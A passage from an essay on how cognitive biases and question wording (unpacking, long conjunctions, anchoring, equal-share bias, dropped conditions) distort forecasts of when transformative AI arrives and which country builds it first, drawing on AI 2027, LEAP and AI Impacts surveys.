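A more detailed description usually has more support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes known ones more prominent. Suppose "the US is first" has support of 7 and "the US is not first" has support of 3, so the judged chance of an American win is 70%. If someone lists the ways the US could fail to be first, and this raises the support for failure to 4.5, the judged chance falls to 61% without any news about the race.

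Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) demonstrated this with doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. They described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", which received an average of 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list. Those three and "none of the above" together received 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

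All these doctors knew that their answers should add up to 100%, so knowing the rule doesn't prevent the effect. The same effect could easily distort forecasts of who will build AGI first. If the options name five American companies and group every Chinese developer under "other", forecasters may give China too low a probability. Naming five Chinese developers and grouping the American ones would bias forecasts in the opposite direction.

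Redelmeier and colleagues also presented the case of a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged the chance of a single outcome: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. These outcomes are periods of time, much like the arrival windows in a forecast of transformative AI. The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay and a 21% chance of dying during it, which add up to 99%.

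Scenario writing can have the same effect. Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts thought through detailed scenarios for a country's future, such as the break-up of Canada, and judged how likely they were. Their probabilities for outcomes that couldn't happen together added up to more than 100%.

The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes had been the better forecasters in the main study. Someone who can see ways for many different futures to happen may find it hard to give any of them a low probability. Scenarios can still reveal neglected possibilities, but experts who use them need to check the total of their probabilities afterwards.

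### *AI 2027* as a long conjunction

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* contains far more events than the Polish scenario, including the intelligence explosion and China's theft of an American model. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that he and his coauthors wrote what they thought most likely on the main points, such as the timing, government involvement and whether the AIs' goals would go wrong. They also filled in many details that they considered unlikely. For example, the scenario specifies which goals the AIs develop, and Lifland recalled giving that outcome a 10% or 20% chance.

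The whole scenario would be very improbable even if every detail were likely. If a scenario makes 20 claims and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all 20 are true is about 1%. This doesn't count against the main points, because the chance that the US leads in 2027 includes every future in which it leads, with or without a stolen model. A critic who shows that the theft is improbable has therefore said little about who leads. But readers who believe the forecast because its details are vivid are making the same mistake that the forecasters made about Poland.

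Lifland said detail was still worth having because vague statements, though more likely to be true, give readers less to disagree with. The scenario also has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills almost everyone, and one in which the leading company slows down and humans survive. The authors thought the race ending more likely. They included the other because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were, and because they wanted to show what success would look like. The second ending is therefore a conditional scenario, and including it doesn't mean they gave it an even chance.

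### Why a story made of likely steps runs early

*AI 2027* couldn't simply describe the most likely event for each month. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Because many such surprises are possible, a story without any is very unlikely. Lifland thought *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more of them, although each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

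Dates built up in this way have a similar problem. Suppose transformative AI requires five steps, one after another. Each step independently has a 70% chance of taking 6 months and a 30% chance of taking 18 months. A writer who gives every step its most likely length will describe a 30-month development.

| Number of slow steps | Total time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 months | 17% |
| 1 | 42 months | 36% |
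| 2 | 54 months | 31% |
| 3 | 66 months | 13% |
| 4 or 5 | 78 or 90 months | 3% |

The 30-month story has a 17% chance of having the right date, and otherwise its date is too early. The median time is 42 months and the mean is 48. The story's date tends to be too early because a step can be much longer than its most likely length, but not much shorter.

This also affects forecasts of who will win. Suppose a forecaster gives the US an 85% chance in a race of 30 months and five percentage points less for every extra year. Anyone who takes the US's chance from the 30-month story will say 85%, but the average over all possible race lengths is 77.5%.

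The steps may not be independent. Perhaps there is an even chance that AI research is easy, and each step has a 90% chance of being fast if it is and a 50% chance if it isn't. Any one step still has a 70% chance of being fast, but the chance that all five are fast rises from 17% to 31%. The median remains 42 months.

*AI 2027* avoids part of this problem because its authors also judged the overall date directly. According to Lifland, the date was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His median had moved later by publication, but everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. A timeline with a long tail of late dates often has its most likely year before its median, so the team could consistently call 2027 a likely year while expecting transformative AI later.

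### Multiplying a long chain of conditions

A forecaster can also break an outcome into steps and multiply their probabilities. For three events, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Longer chains work the same way, with each probability conditional on all the earlier steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies the rule to a ten-step chain leading to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance to inventing the necessary algorithms, 40% to AI that learns faster than people do, and 16% to running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker. They gave 60% to cheap, capable robots and 46% to a huge expansion of chip and power production. The last five steps were avoiding serious delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.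 They gave each of these a chance of 70% to 95%, and the product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%.

None of the ten figures looks extreme, but their product is very low. Their geometric average is 58%. To reach an overall chance of 10%, the average would have to be 79%, and to reach 50% it would have to be 93%.

Critics say that people who build such chains set the later probabilities too low, because they don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples was a 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying roughly even odds at each of six stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed and should have better than even odds at the fifth, though Trump's victory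 doesn't prove that 2% was wrong.

Suppose there is an even chance that building transformative AI is easy. If it is easy, each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is not, each has a 30% chance. Before any step is attempted, each has a 60% chance. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the correct conditional probabilities are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, and the chance that all five steps succeed is 30%. A forecaster who uses the unconditional 60% for every step gets 8%.

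Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, so the dispute is about whether they raised the later estimates enough. If a forecaster became certain of the first two steps and changed nothing else, the result would rise only from 0.4% to 1.7%. But AI that learned faster than people might also help to design cheaper chips and better robots, in which case the later estimates should rise too. The kind of noise Costello and Watts describe would lower the result further. If a forecaster believes that each of ten steps is 95% likely given the earlier ones, the joint probability is 60%, but if noise lowers each answer to 86%, the product is 22%.

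A chain also leaves out every route that skips a step. Someone might multiply the probabilities of four conditions for a Chinese win and get 5%: enough chips (40%), algorithms as good as America's (50%), a single national project (50%) and no effective American response (50%). But China could also win without a national project, or because American companies slowed down. If those other routes together have a 10% chance and don't overlap with the first, China's chance is 15%. Whether a step is necessary also depends on the definition of transformative AI. Robots are necessary if AI has to do nearly all valuable work, but a system that only did science could meet Karnofsky's definition.

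There is still a good case for chains. When steps really are necessary, their probabilities do multiply, and Tversky and Kahneman note that people usually overestimate joint probabilities when they judge them directly. They also note that people tend to favour outcomes reached by a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Someone who pictures a smooth path to transformative AI may therefore give too little weight to the many things that could interrupt it. A chain shows what those things are and lets critics say which number they would change. A low product isn't enough reason to reject a chain, because the joint probability of many uncertain steps often really is low.

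Support theory suggests why the two sides find it hard to agree. A list of ten necessary steps is also a list of ten ways to fail, so it makes failure seem more probable, while a critic's list of alternative routes makes success seem more probable. A forecaster can guard against this by estimating every outcome in equal detail and adding up the probabilities. If the chain gives China a 5% chance of being first, and separate estimates give the US 75%, other countries 5% and nobody 5%, the total is only 90%. At least one of the four figures must be too low, and the routes missing from the Chinese chain are a good place to start checking.

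## Anchoring and the wording of the question

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number the forecaster has already seen, and it can happen even when that number is uninformative. A forecaster estimating the US's chance of building transformative AI first may be anchored by a market price, a colleague's figure or their own answer to an earlier question.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

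People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the low estimates, and the gap between the groups, to students multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting upwards by too little.

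They think the same habit explains why people tend to overestimate the probability that several events will all happen. In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. People seem to start from 90% and adjust down too little.

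### When a forecaster should move towards a number

Moving a forecast towards a number is often reasonable. Suppose a forecaster gives the US a 60% chance of being first, then learns that the price on a busy prediction market implies 80%. The traders may know something the forecaster doesn't, so a forecaster who trusts them as much as their own judgement could sensibly move to 70%. Moving just as far towards a number spun on a wheel would be a mistake. Someone who sees only the final 70% can't tell whether the forecaster learned from the number or was anchored by it, so experimenters use numbers that carry no information about the question.

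The numbers in a survey question are harder to classify. A respondent who is asked about the next 10, 20 and 50 years might infer that the researchers consider those periods plausible. Their choice of periods is weak evidence, and the respondent may give it too much weight.

Even reasonable updating causes problems when someone combines forecasts. Suppose ten people would average 60% on their own, but all see the market's 80% and move halfway, to an average of 70%. An analyst who then averages that 70% with the market's 80% gets 75%, which gives the market three-quarters of the weight instead of the intended half.

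### Asking for a date or for a probability

A forecaster can describe a timeline as the year by which transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving, or as the probability that it arrives by a given year. The two answers should be consistent, but often aren't.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the wording of a question changes the odds people give, using 24 quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that they thought had a 10% chance of being too low, or of being too high. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that the true value was higher or lower. If the wording had made no difference, their median answer would have been 9 to 1. It was 3 to 1, perhaps because they started from even odds. Neither group was well calibrated. Events that the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, while events that the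 second group gave a 34% chance on average happened 26% of the time.

The research group AI Impacts used both methods in its October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away, in about 2057.

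A pull towards even odds doesn't easily explain this gap, because it would leave a belief of exactly 50% unchanged. The fixed dates may also have had an effect, if a date 50 years ahead made a distant arrival seem more normal. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they didn't know which method was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the survey's headline date of 2047.

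### Tasks, occupations and other names for the same thing

Another group of researchers in the same survey estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

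Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and don't claim to know the cause. In addition to the difference in framing, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

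Readers can easily mistake this for a difference in difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the earlier milestone as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a gap of decades between the two milestones would be unsurprising.

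The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by five times as much. The trend is still informative because AI Impacts kept the wording the same, but a single date from either question is hard to interpret without the wording of the question. The forecasts are also old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon".

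Naming an event can also change the probability people assign to it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a survey of people who had taken part in a forecasting tournament in 2022. One question defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak. The median AI specialist gave this a 15% chance by 2070. Another question asked about the same growth by 2100 without calling it transformative AI, and the median was 5%. Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The specialists probably answered the first question with their own idea of transformative AI in mind. Only 23 specialists responded, but a larger group of 58 experts made the same error, with medians of 16% and 10%.

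In the same survey, about 36% of experts gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070. But 61% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Some people evidently agree with a forecast they would give less than a 50% chance.

### Very small probabilities

The largest effect of an answer format comes from a public survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. People who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When respondents gave a "1 in X" chance instead, on a form that listed some familiar risks for comparison, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

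Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible may write 1% or 5% because these seem very small. The other format makes it easy to give a much smaller number, but its examples may also act as anchors. Because the format and the examples changed together, the result doesn't show how much each affected the answers, or which median is closer to what people believed.

A critic later cited this result while questioning the wording of the Institute's expert panel, LEAP. A co-author of the panel's report replied that the critic had confused framing, which is mainly about how a question is phrased, with the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities, which the co-author believed had caused the extinction result. The co-author agreed that framing matters and said the panel was running tests of it.

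The distinction is fair, and it means that changing the question's format is unlikely to turn a 70% chance of an American win into one in a million. It also fits AI Impacts' finding that three differently worded questions about extinction had medians of 5% or 10%, though those questions did not vary how people expressed the number. But the surveys about dates show that format can matter a great deal for middling probabilities too.

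A race forecast also contains very small probabilities. A forecaster might think a country other than the US or China has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a race that ends before 2029, but write 2% because the form uses percentages. If they do this for every arrival window, the combined probability they give the US and China will be almost two percentage points too low in each.

### The pull towards equal shares

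A list of options can act as an anchor even if it contains no numbers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the options they are given, a bias they call partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

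This is related to the unpacking effect, but Fox and Clemen argue that being reminded of overlooked possibilities can't fully explain their results. A forecaster who had already thought of every option would still be drawn toward giving them equal probabilities.

A question's wording can change which options people have in mind, even if it doesn't list any. "Will Sunday be the hottest day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Which day will be hottest, and how likely is it to be Sunday?" suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a set of 2003 experiments on this effect, using 603 American participants. In one problem, a company would offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants, and participants read part of a recommendation letter for one of them. The median estimate of that applicant's chance of an offer was 70% when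 the wording suggested only two outcomes, an offer or no offer, and 50% when it drew attention to all the applicants.

Four of the five estimates in the replication differed in the expected direction, though most effects were smaller than in the original experiments. The fifth, about whether IBM would be the day's best performer among 30 large stocks, showed no clear difference. The wording also did not affect how many people chose a bet on IBM over a guaranteed $10.

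To see what this could do to a race forecast, suppose that a forecaster's answer is a weighted average of their belief and an equal share:

answer = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of options and *w* is the weight on equal shares. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model of this kind. The table assumes a weight of 30% and invented beliefs.

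| Who is first | Belief | Answer with "US, China" | Answer with all four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 71% | 70% | 57% |
| China | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Other country | 4% | not listed | 10% |
| No clear leader | 5% | not listed | 11% |

The 70% is too low, although it is close to the forecaster's unconditional 71%. A question that lists only two countries is conditional on one of them winning, and on that condition the forecaster believes the US has a 78% chance (71 divided by 91). The short list therefore makes the race look closer than the forecaster thinks it is. The long list more than doubles the chance of the two less likely outcomes, from 9% to 21%. Slightly more than half of the fall in the US figure from 70% to 57% comes from properly including the other outcomes, and the rest comes from the pull of equal shares. A reader who saw only the two figures might mistake the fall for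 a loss of confidence in the US.

Dividing time into windows has the same effect. The second forecaster in the race tables gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving before January 2037. With three windows before that date and one after it, putting the same weight on equal shares raises this to 50.5%. Splitting the last window into three would instead raise it to 43%. In the gentler race table, the four-window distortion would raise the US's overall chance from 59% to 62% without any change in the forecaster's view of either country.

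The choice of extremes matters too. LEAP's first survey offered its panel slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The critic who cited the extinction result objected that even the slow scenario described impressive systems, such as household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that no option covered less progress. An author replied that panellists were to choose the "best matching" scenario, so the slow one covered anything slower. That makes the list complete, but a fourth option for hardly any progress might still have attracted a larger share, since the average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" (a vote share, not a probability).

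Wording can affect conditional probabilities as well. Fox and Levav's *Partition-Edit-Count* argues that people often divide the possibilities into a few cases, cross out those that the condition rules out and count what is left. Participants' answers changed with small differences in wording and with how events were grouped. A forecaster who has no idea who would win a race in the 2040s may say 50% because two countries are left. Another may reach 50% by weighing China's chip industry against the American lead. Both forecasts would appear as 50% in a table, though only the second reflects any information about the race.

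### Stating the overall figure first

If people adjust too little from a number they have just given, the order of the questions should matter. Suppose a forecaster has the beliefs in the gentler race table and Kokotajlo's original timeline. They first give the US a 71% chance overall, then estimate its chance in each window, moving only 60% of the way (an invented figure) from 71% to what they believe. The next table compares this with two ways of starting with the windows, in which the forecaster moves 60% of the way from their previous answer to what they believe.

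| Arrival window | Belief | Overall figure first | Earliest window first | Latest window first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 90% | 82% | 90% | 81% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 75% | 73% | 81% | 67% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 60% | 64% | 68% | 56% |
| Later | 50% | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Overall chance implied | 71% | 71% | 76% | 66% |

Asking for the overall figure first shrinks the difference between the earliest and latest windows from 40 points to 24. The answers would then greatly understate how much importance the forecaster gives to "especially if it comes soon". A coherence check wouldn't catch the error, because the four answers still average to 71%. Asking about the windows first preserves more of the difference but makes the overall figure depend on which window comes first.

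This is a prediction from the theory of anchoring. The evidence on order is indirect, because neither of the following studies collected an overall probability and its parts in both orders. The researchers who gave AI Impacts such late dates for full automation had considered particular occupations first, but too much else differed between the questions to attribute the late dates to the order. Ding and Feldman found that it made no difference whether people estimated IBM's chance before or after choosing between the bet and the $10. But the wording did seem to matter to people who saw the IBM estimate before any other problem, though not to everyone else. Their answers averaged 22% with one wording and 14% with the other. Earlier questions may therefore change how people approach later ones, although only one of the two statistical tests met the stricter standard that Ding and Feldman had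 set for this analysis.

Some survey questions need a particular order. The Forecasting Research Institute had good reason to ask LEAP's members how likely AGI was to arrive before asking what year it would arrive if it did. A race forecaster has no similar need to give the overall chance of an American win before the chance in each window.

### Comparing the remedies

Asking about the windows first is the simplest remedy, and it suits the race because a single overall figure hides the differences between windows. However, the answer for the first window then anchors the later ones. Randomly assigning half the forecasters to start with the earliest window and half with the latest would offset much of this effect. In the example, averaging the two orders gives an overall chance of 71% and window figures of 85%, 74%, 62% and 54%, which are all closer to the forecaster's beliefs than the figures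 obtained by asking for the overall chance first. This improves the group's average, but each member's answers remain distorted.

Asking a question in two formats shows how much the format matters, and averaging the results sometimes helps. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the two groups' figures of 10% and 34% average to 22%, close to the 24% and 26% of cases in which the events happened. This worked because the errors fell on opposite sides of the truth, which researchers can't count on. Averaging doesn't help with the extinction survey, where the two formats gave 5% and 1 in 15 million. The arithmetic mean is about 2.5% and the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000, and choosing between them requires already having an opinion about which format to trust. Researchers should publish both results when they are this far apart.

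Recording each person's estimate before they see anyone else's keeps them from anchoring on other people's numbers and lets researchers see what discussion changed. In the 2022 tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% as they worked in teams, while the spread among the nine AI specialists grew by 35%. Hadshar reports both figures but can't say whether the superforecasters learned from each other or merely anchored on each other, and no outcome will settle that question for years. Independent estimates don't help with an anchor in the forecasting question itself, since everyone reads the same wording.

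Asking for a range doesn't remove the pull towards equal shares. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people who gave lower and upper probabilities still showed the bias. The weighted-average model can be used to correct for it. In the example with four leaders, we take the American 57%, subtract the 7.5 points that come from equal shares, and divide by 0.7 to get back to 71%. But this requires knowing the weight, which varies with how much each person knows. It is easier to give different forecasters different lists, one with "other country" as a single option and another with several countries named, and see whether the American figure differs.

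Someone forecasting alone can't use random groups, but they can make an estimate for each window from earliest to latest, put the answers away, and repeat the estimates from latest to earliest a week later. If they remember the first set, it will anchor the second, so the difference between the two probably understates how much the order matters.

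## How conditions are lost between the forecast and its readers

Most people see a forecast in a summary, a heading or a news story. Writers who shorten a forecast often leave out its condition, or don't say whether a date is the most likely one or the median. The shortened version can then read as a different forecast from the one that was made.

### AGI "by 2050"

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked in what year they would agree, if that happened. AGI meant a commercially available system that could beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

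The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Institute's heading for these results ends "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reader would naturally conclude that the typical expert sees an even chance of AGI by 2050, but without the condition that AGI arrives this century, the chance is about 40% (80% of 50%).

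| AGI by | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date in the heading.

This calculation is approximate because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 90%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an 80%, 40% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The median answers are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives unconditional chances for 2050 of 72%, 32% and 25%, with a median of 32%. The product of the medians would be exactly right if the experts who thought AGI more likely also expected it sooner, because the same person would then give the median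 answer to both questions. The Institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

Dropping the condition can also distort a forecast of who wins. The experts' figures imply a 20% chance of each of five outcomes: arrival by 2039, from 2040 to 2050, from 2051 to 2065, from 2066 to 2100, and no arrival before 2100. If a forecaster gives the US an 80%, 65%, 55% and 50% chance of being first in the four arrival periods, respectively, the chance that the US builds AGI first this century is 50%. Someone who mistook the conditional dates for unconditional ones would give each period 25% instead of 20% and get 62.5%.

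The heading also leaves out the panel, although the experts were forecasting whether the panel would agree. A footnote to the same post leaves it out too, and describes the milestone as AI that outperforms "the top human performance", which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. According to another heading, experts predict that AI "will be able to" complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but the median expert gave that a 50% chance.

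### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first report, in November 2025, contained a more serious error. The Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and condenses years of research into days or weeks. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely the scenario was.

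Two critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the difference. One compared it to an election, in which a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The chance of winning also depends on how uncertain the vote share is, so an exact conversion requires its variance, as Barnfield notes. In a two-way race, the candidate is almost certain to win if the forecast has a standard deviation of two points, but has only about a 69% chance if the standard deviation is ten points.

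The LEAP question has a further complication, because the vote depends on how AI progresses and on how well the panel judges it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The expected vote share is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

That is also the best answer under the survey's scoring rule, which penalised squared errors. If the rule had penalised absolute errors, the best answer would have been 20%, because the expert thinks that is the more likely result.

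Working backwards from the 23% to the chance of rapid progress is no easier. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an expected vote share of 23% implies less than a 5% chance of rapid progress. If the expert instead expects 95% of the panel to choose rapid progress when it happens and 5% to choose it when it doesn't, the same vote share implies a 20% chance.

Some respondents probably answered a different question from the one they were asked. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it. In a footnote, the Institute itself described a third version of the question, about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

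The Institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas a vote gives a result that researchers can use to score the forecasts. One of the researchers argued that asking about votes also helps with experts who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because they can still predict what everyone else will say. The researcher also objected that the critics were making too much of one question, since the report had five main findings and several kinds of evidence for each.

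The need to score forecasts is a good reason to ask experts about the vote, but it doesn't justify reporting their answers as probabilities. One critic suggested asking experts to forecast the vote and also to give their own probability of each scenario, which Karger and colleagues asked for in their survey of economists.

By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected the report and its own forum post, which now give 23% as the expected share of panelists. The correction can't show which question each respondent had in mind.

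### Old most likely years and new medians

*AI 2027* (2025) caused confusion about what kind of estimate the date in its title was. In a note added seven months after publication, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year, or mode, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, meaning AI that matches top experts, was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

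The group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, and newspapers reported a large delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and to reach superintelligence in 2034. A reader who compares 2034 with the year in the scenario's title would infer a delay of seven years.

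The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several errors in the press coverage. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. They also treated the model's default settings as Kokotajlo's view, but the settings reflected Lifland's. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

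A model run with median inputs doesn't necessarily produce the median date. Suppose AGI requires two steps, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each step is two years, so a model with median inputs gives four years. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is seven years. A story made of likely steps tends to place events too early for the same reason.

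Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. The newspapers were right that he expected AGI later than before, but comparing the old mode with a new median makes the delay look longer. Some coverage also implied that the group had been confident about 2027, which the group denies.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, admitting that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently", and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. Even people who followed the project closely confused the mode with the median. In one online discussion, a commenter wrote that the scenario was faster than its authors' mode, and one of the authors had to correct "mode" to "median".

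Another reader thought it misleading to build a scenario around the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. One author replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles was acceptable if the authors were open about the choice. That seems a reasonable standard for a scenario, but they didn't fully meet it, because they put 2027 in the title and didn't make their medians prominent.

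The delay also did not last. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for AGI earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues were giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Someone who had read only the January stories would have thought that Kokotajlo's group was moving away from 2027.

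### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Part of the change in 2026 may reflect a condition that the forecasters hadn't settled. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and clarified what they were forecasting. Their earlier supplementary material had implied that the dates allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but they hadn't thought much about this, and some of them had been assuming there would be none. From August on, all their forecasts were conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible.

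A forecaster who switches from an unconditional date to one that assumes no slowdown will report an earlier date, even without learning anything new about AI. This makes forecasts from before and after the switch hard to compare.

The November forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 had a similar condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The text gives the condition in brackets, but the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits it. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out 2027, and a 70% chance of arrival in 2027 without such a slowdown. The unconditional chance is 0.7 × 70%, or 49%, so arrival in 2027 is likely under the condition but slightly less likely than not overall.

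The condition is especially important because Lifland and colleagues want it to be false, and they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Someone who reads only the title could conclude that the intelligence explosion will come in 2027 whatever anyone does, which is nearly the opposite of their message.

The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported the forecast two days later in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The headline means roughly that a former OpenAI researcher has changed their mind and a superhuman AI researcher may arrive next year. It drops the condition, though the article keeps it and warns readers that one of the estimates behind the forecast was a guess. The page's description, the short text that search engines and social media can display, also says the predicted arrival has moved five months earlier.

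The five months came from a different comparison. Lifland and colleagues had estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario, provided that the evaluation group METR was right about progress at Anthropic. The 凤凰网 article explains this correctly. People who saw only the headline and description would have missed both conditions and got the wrong figure for the size of the change.

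### What a single year leaves out

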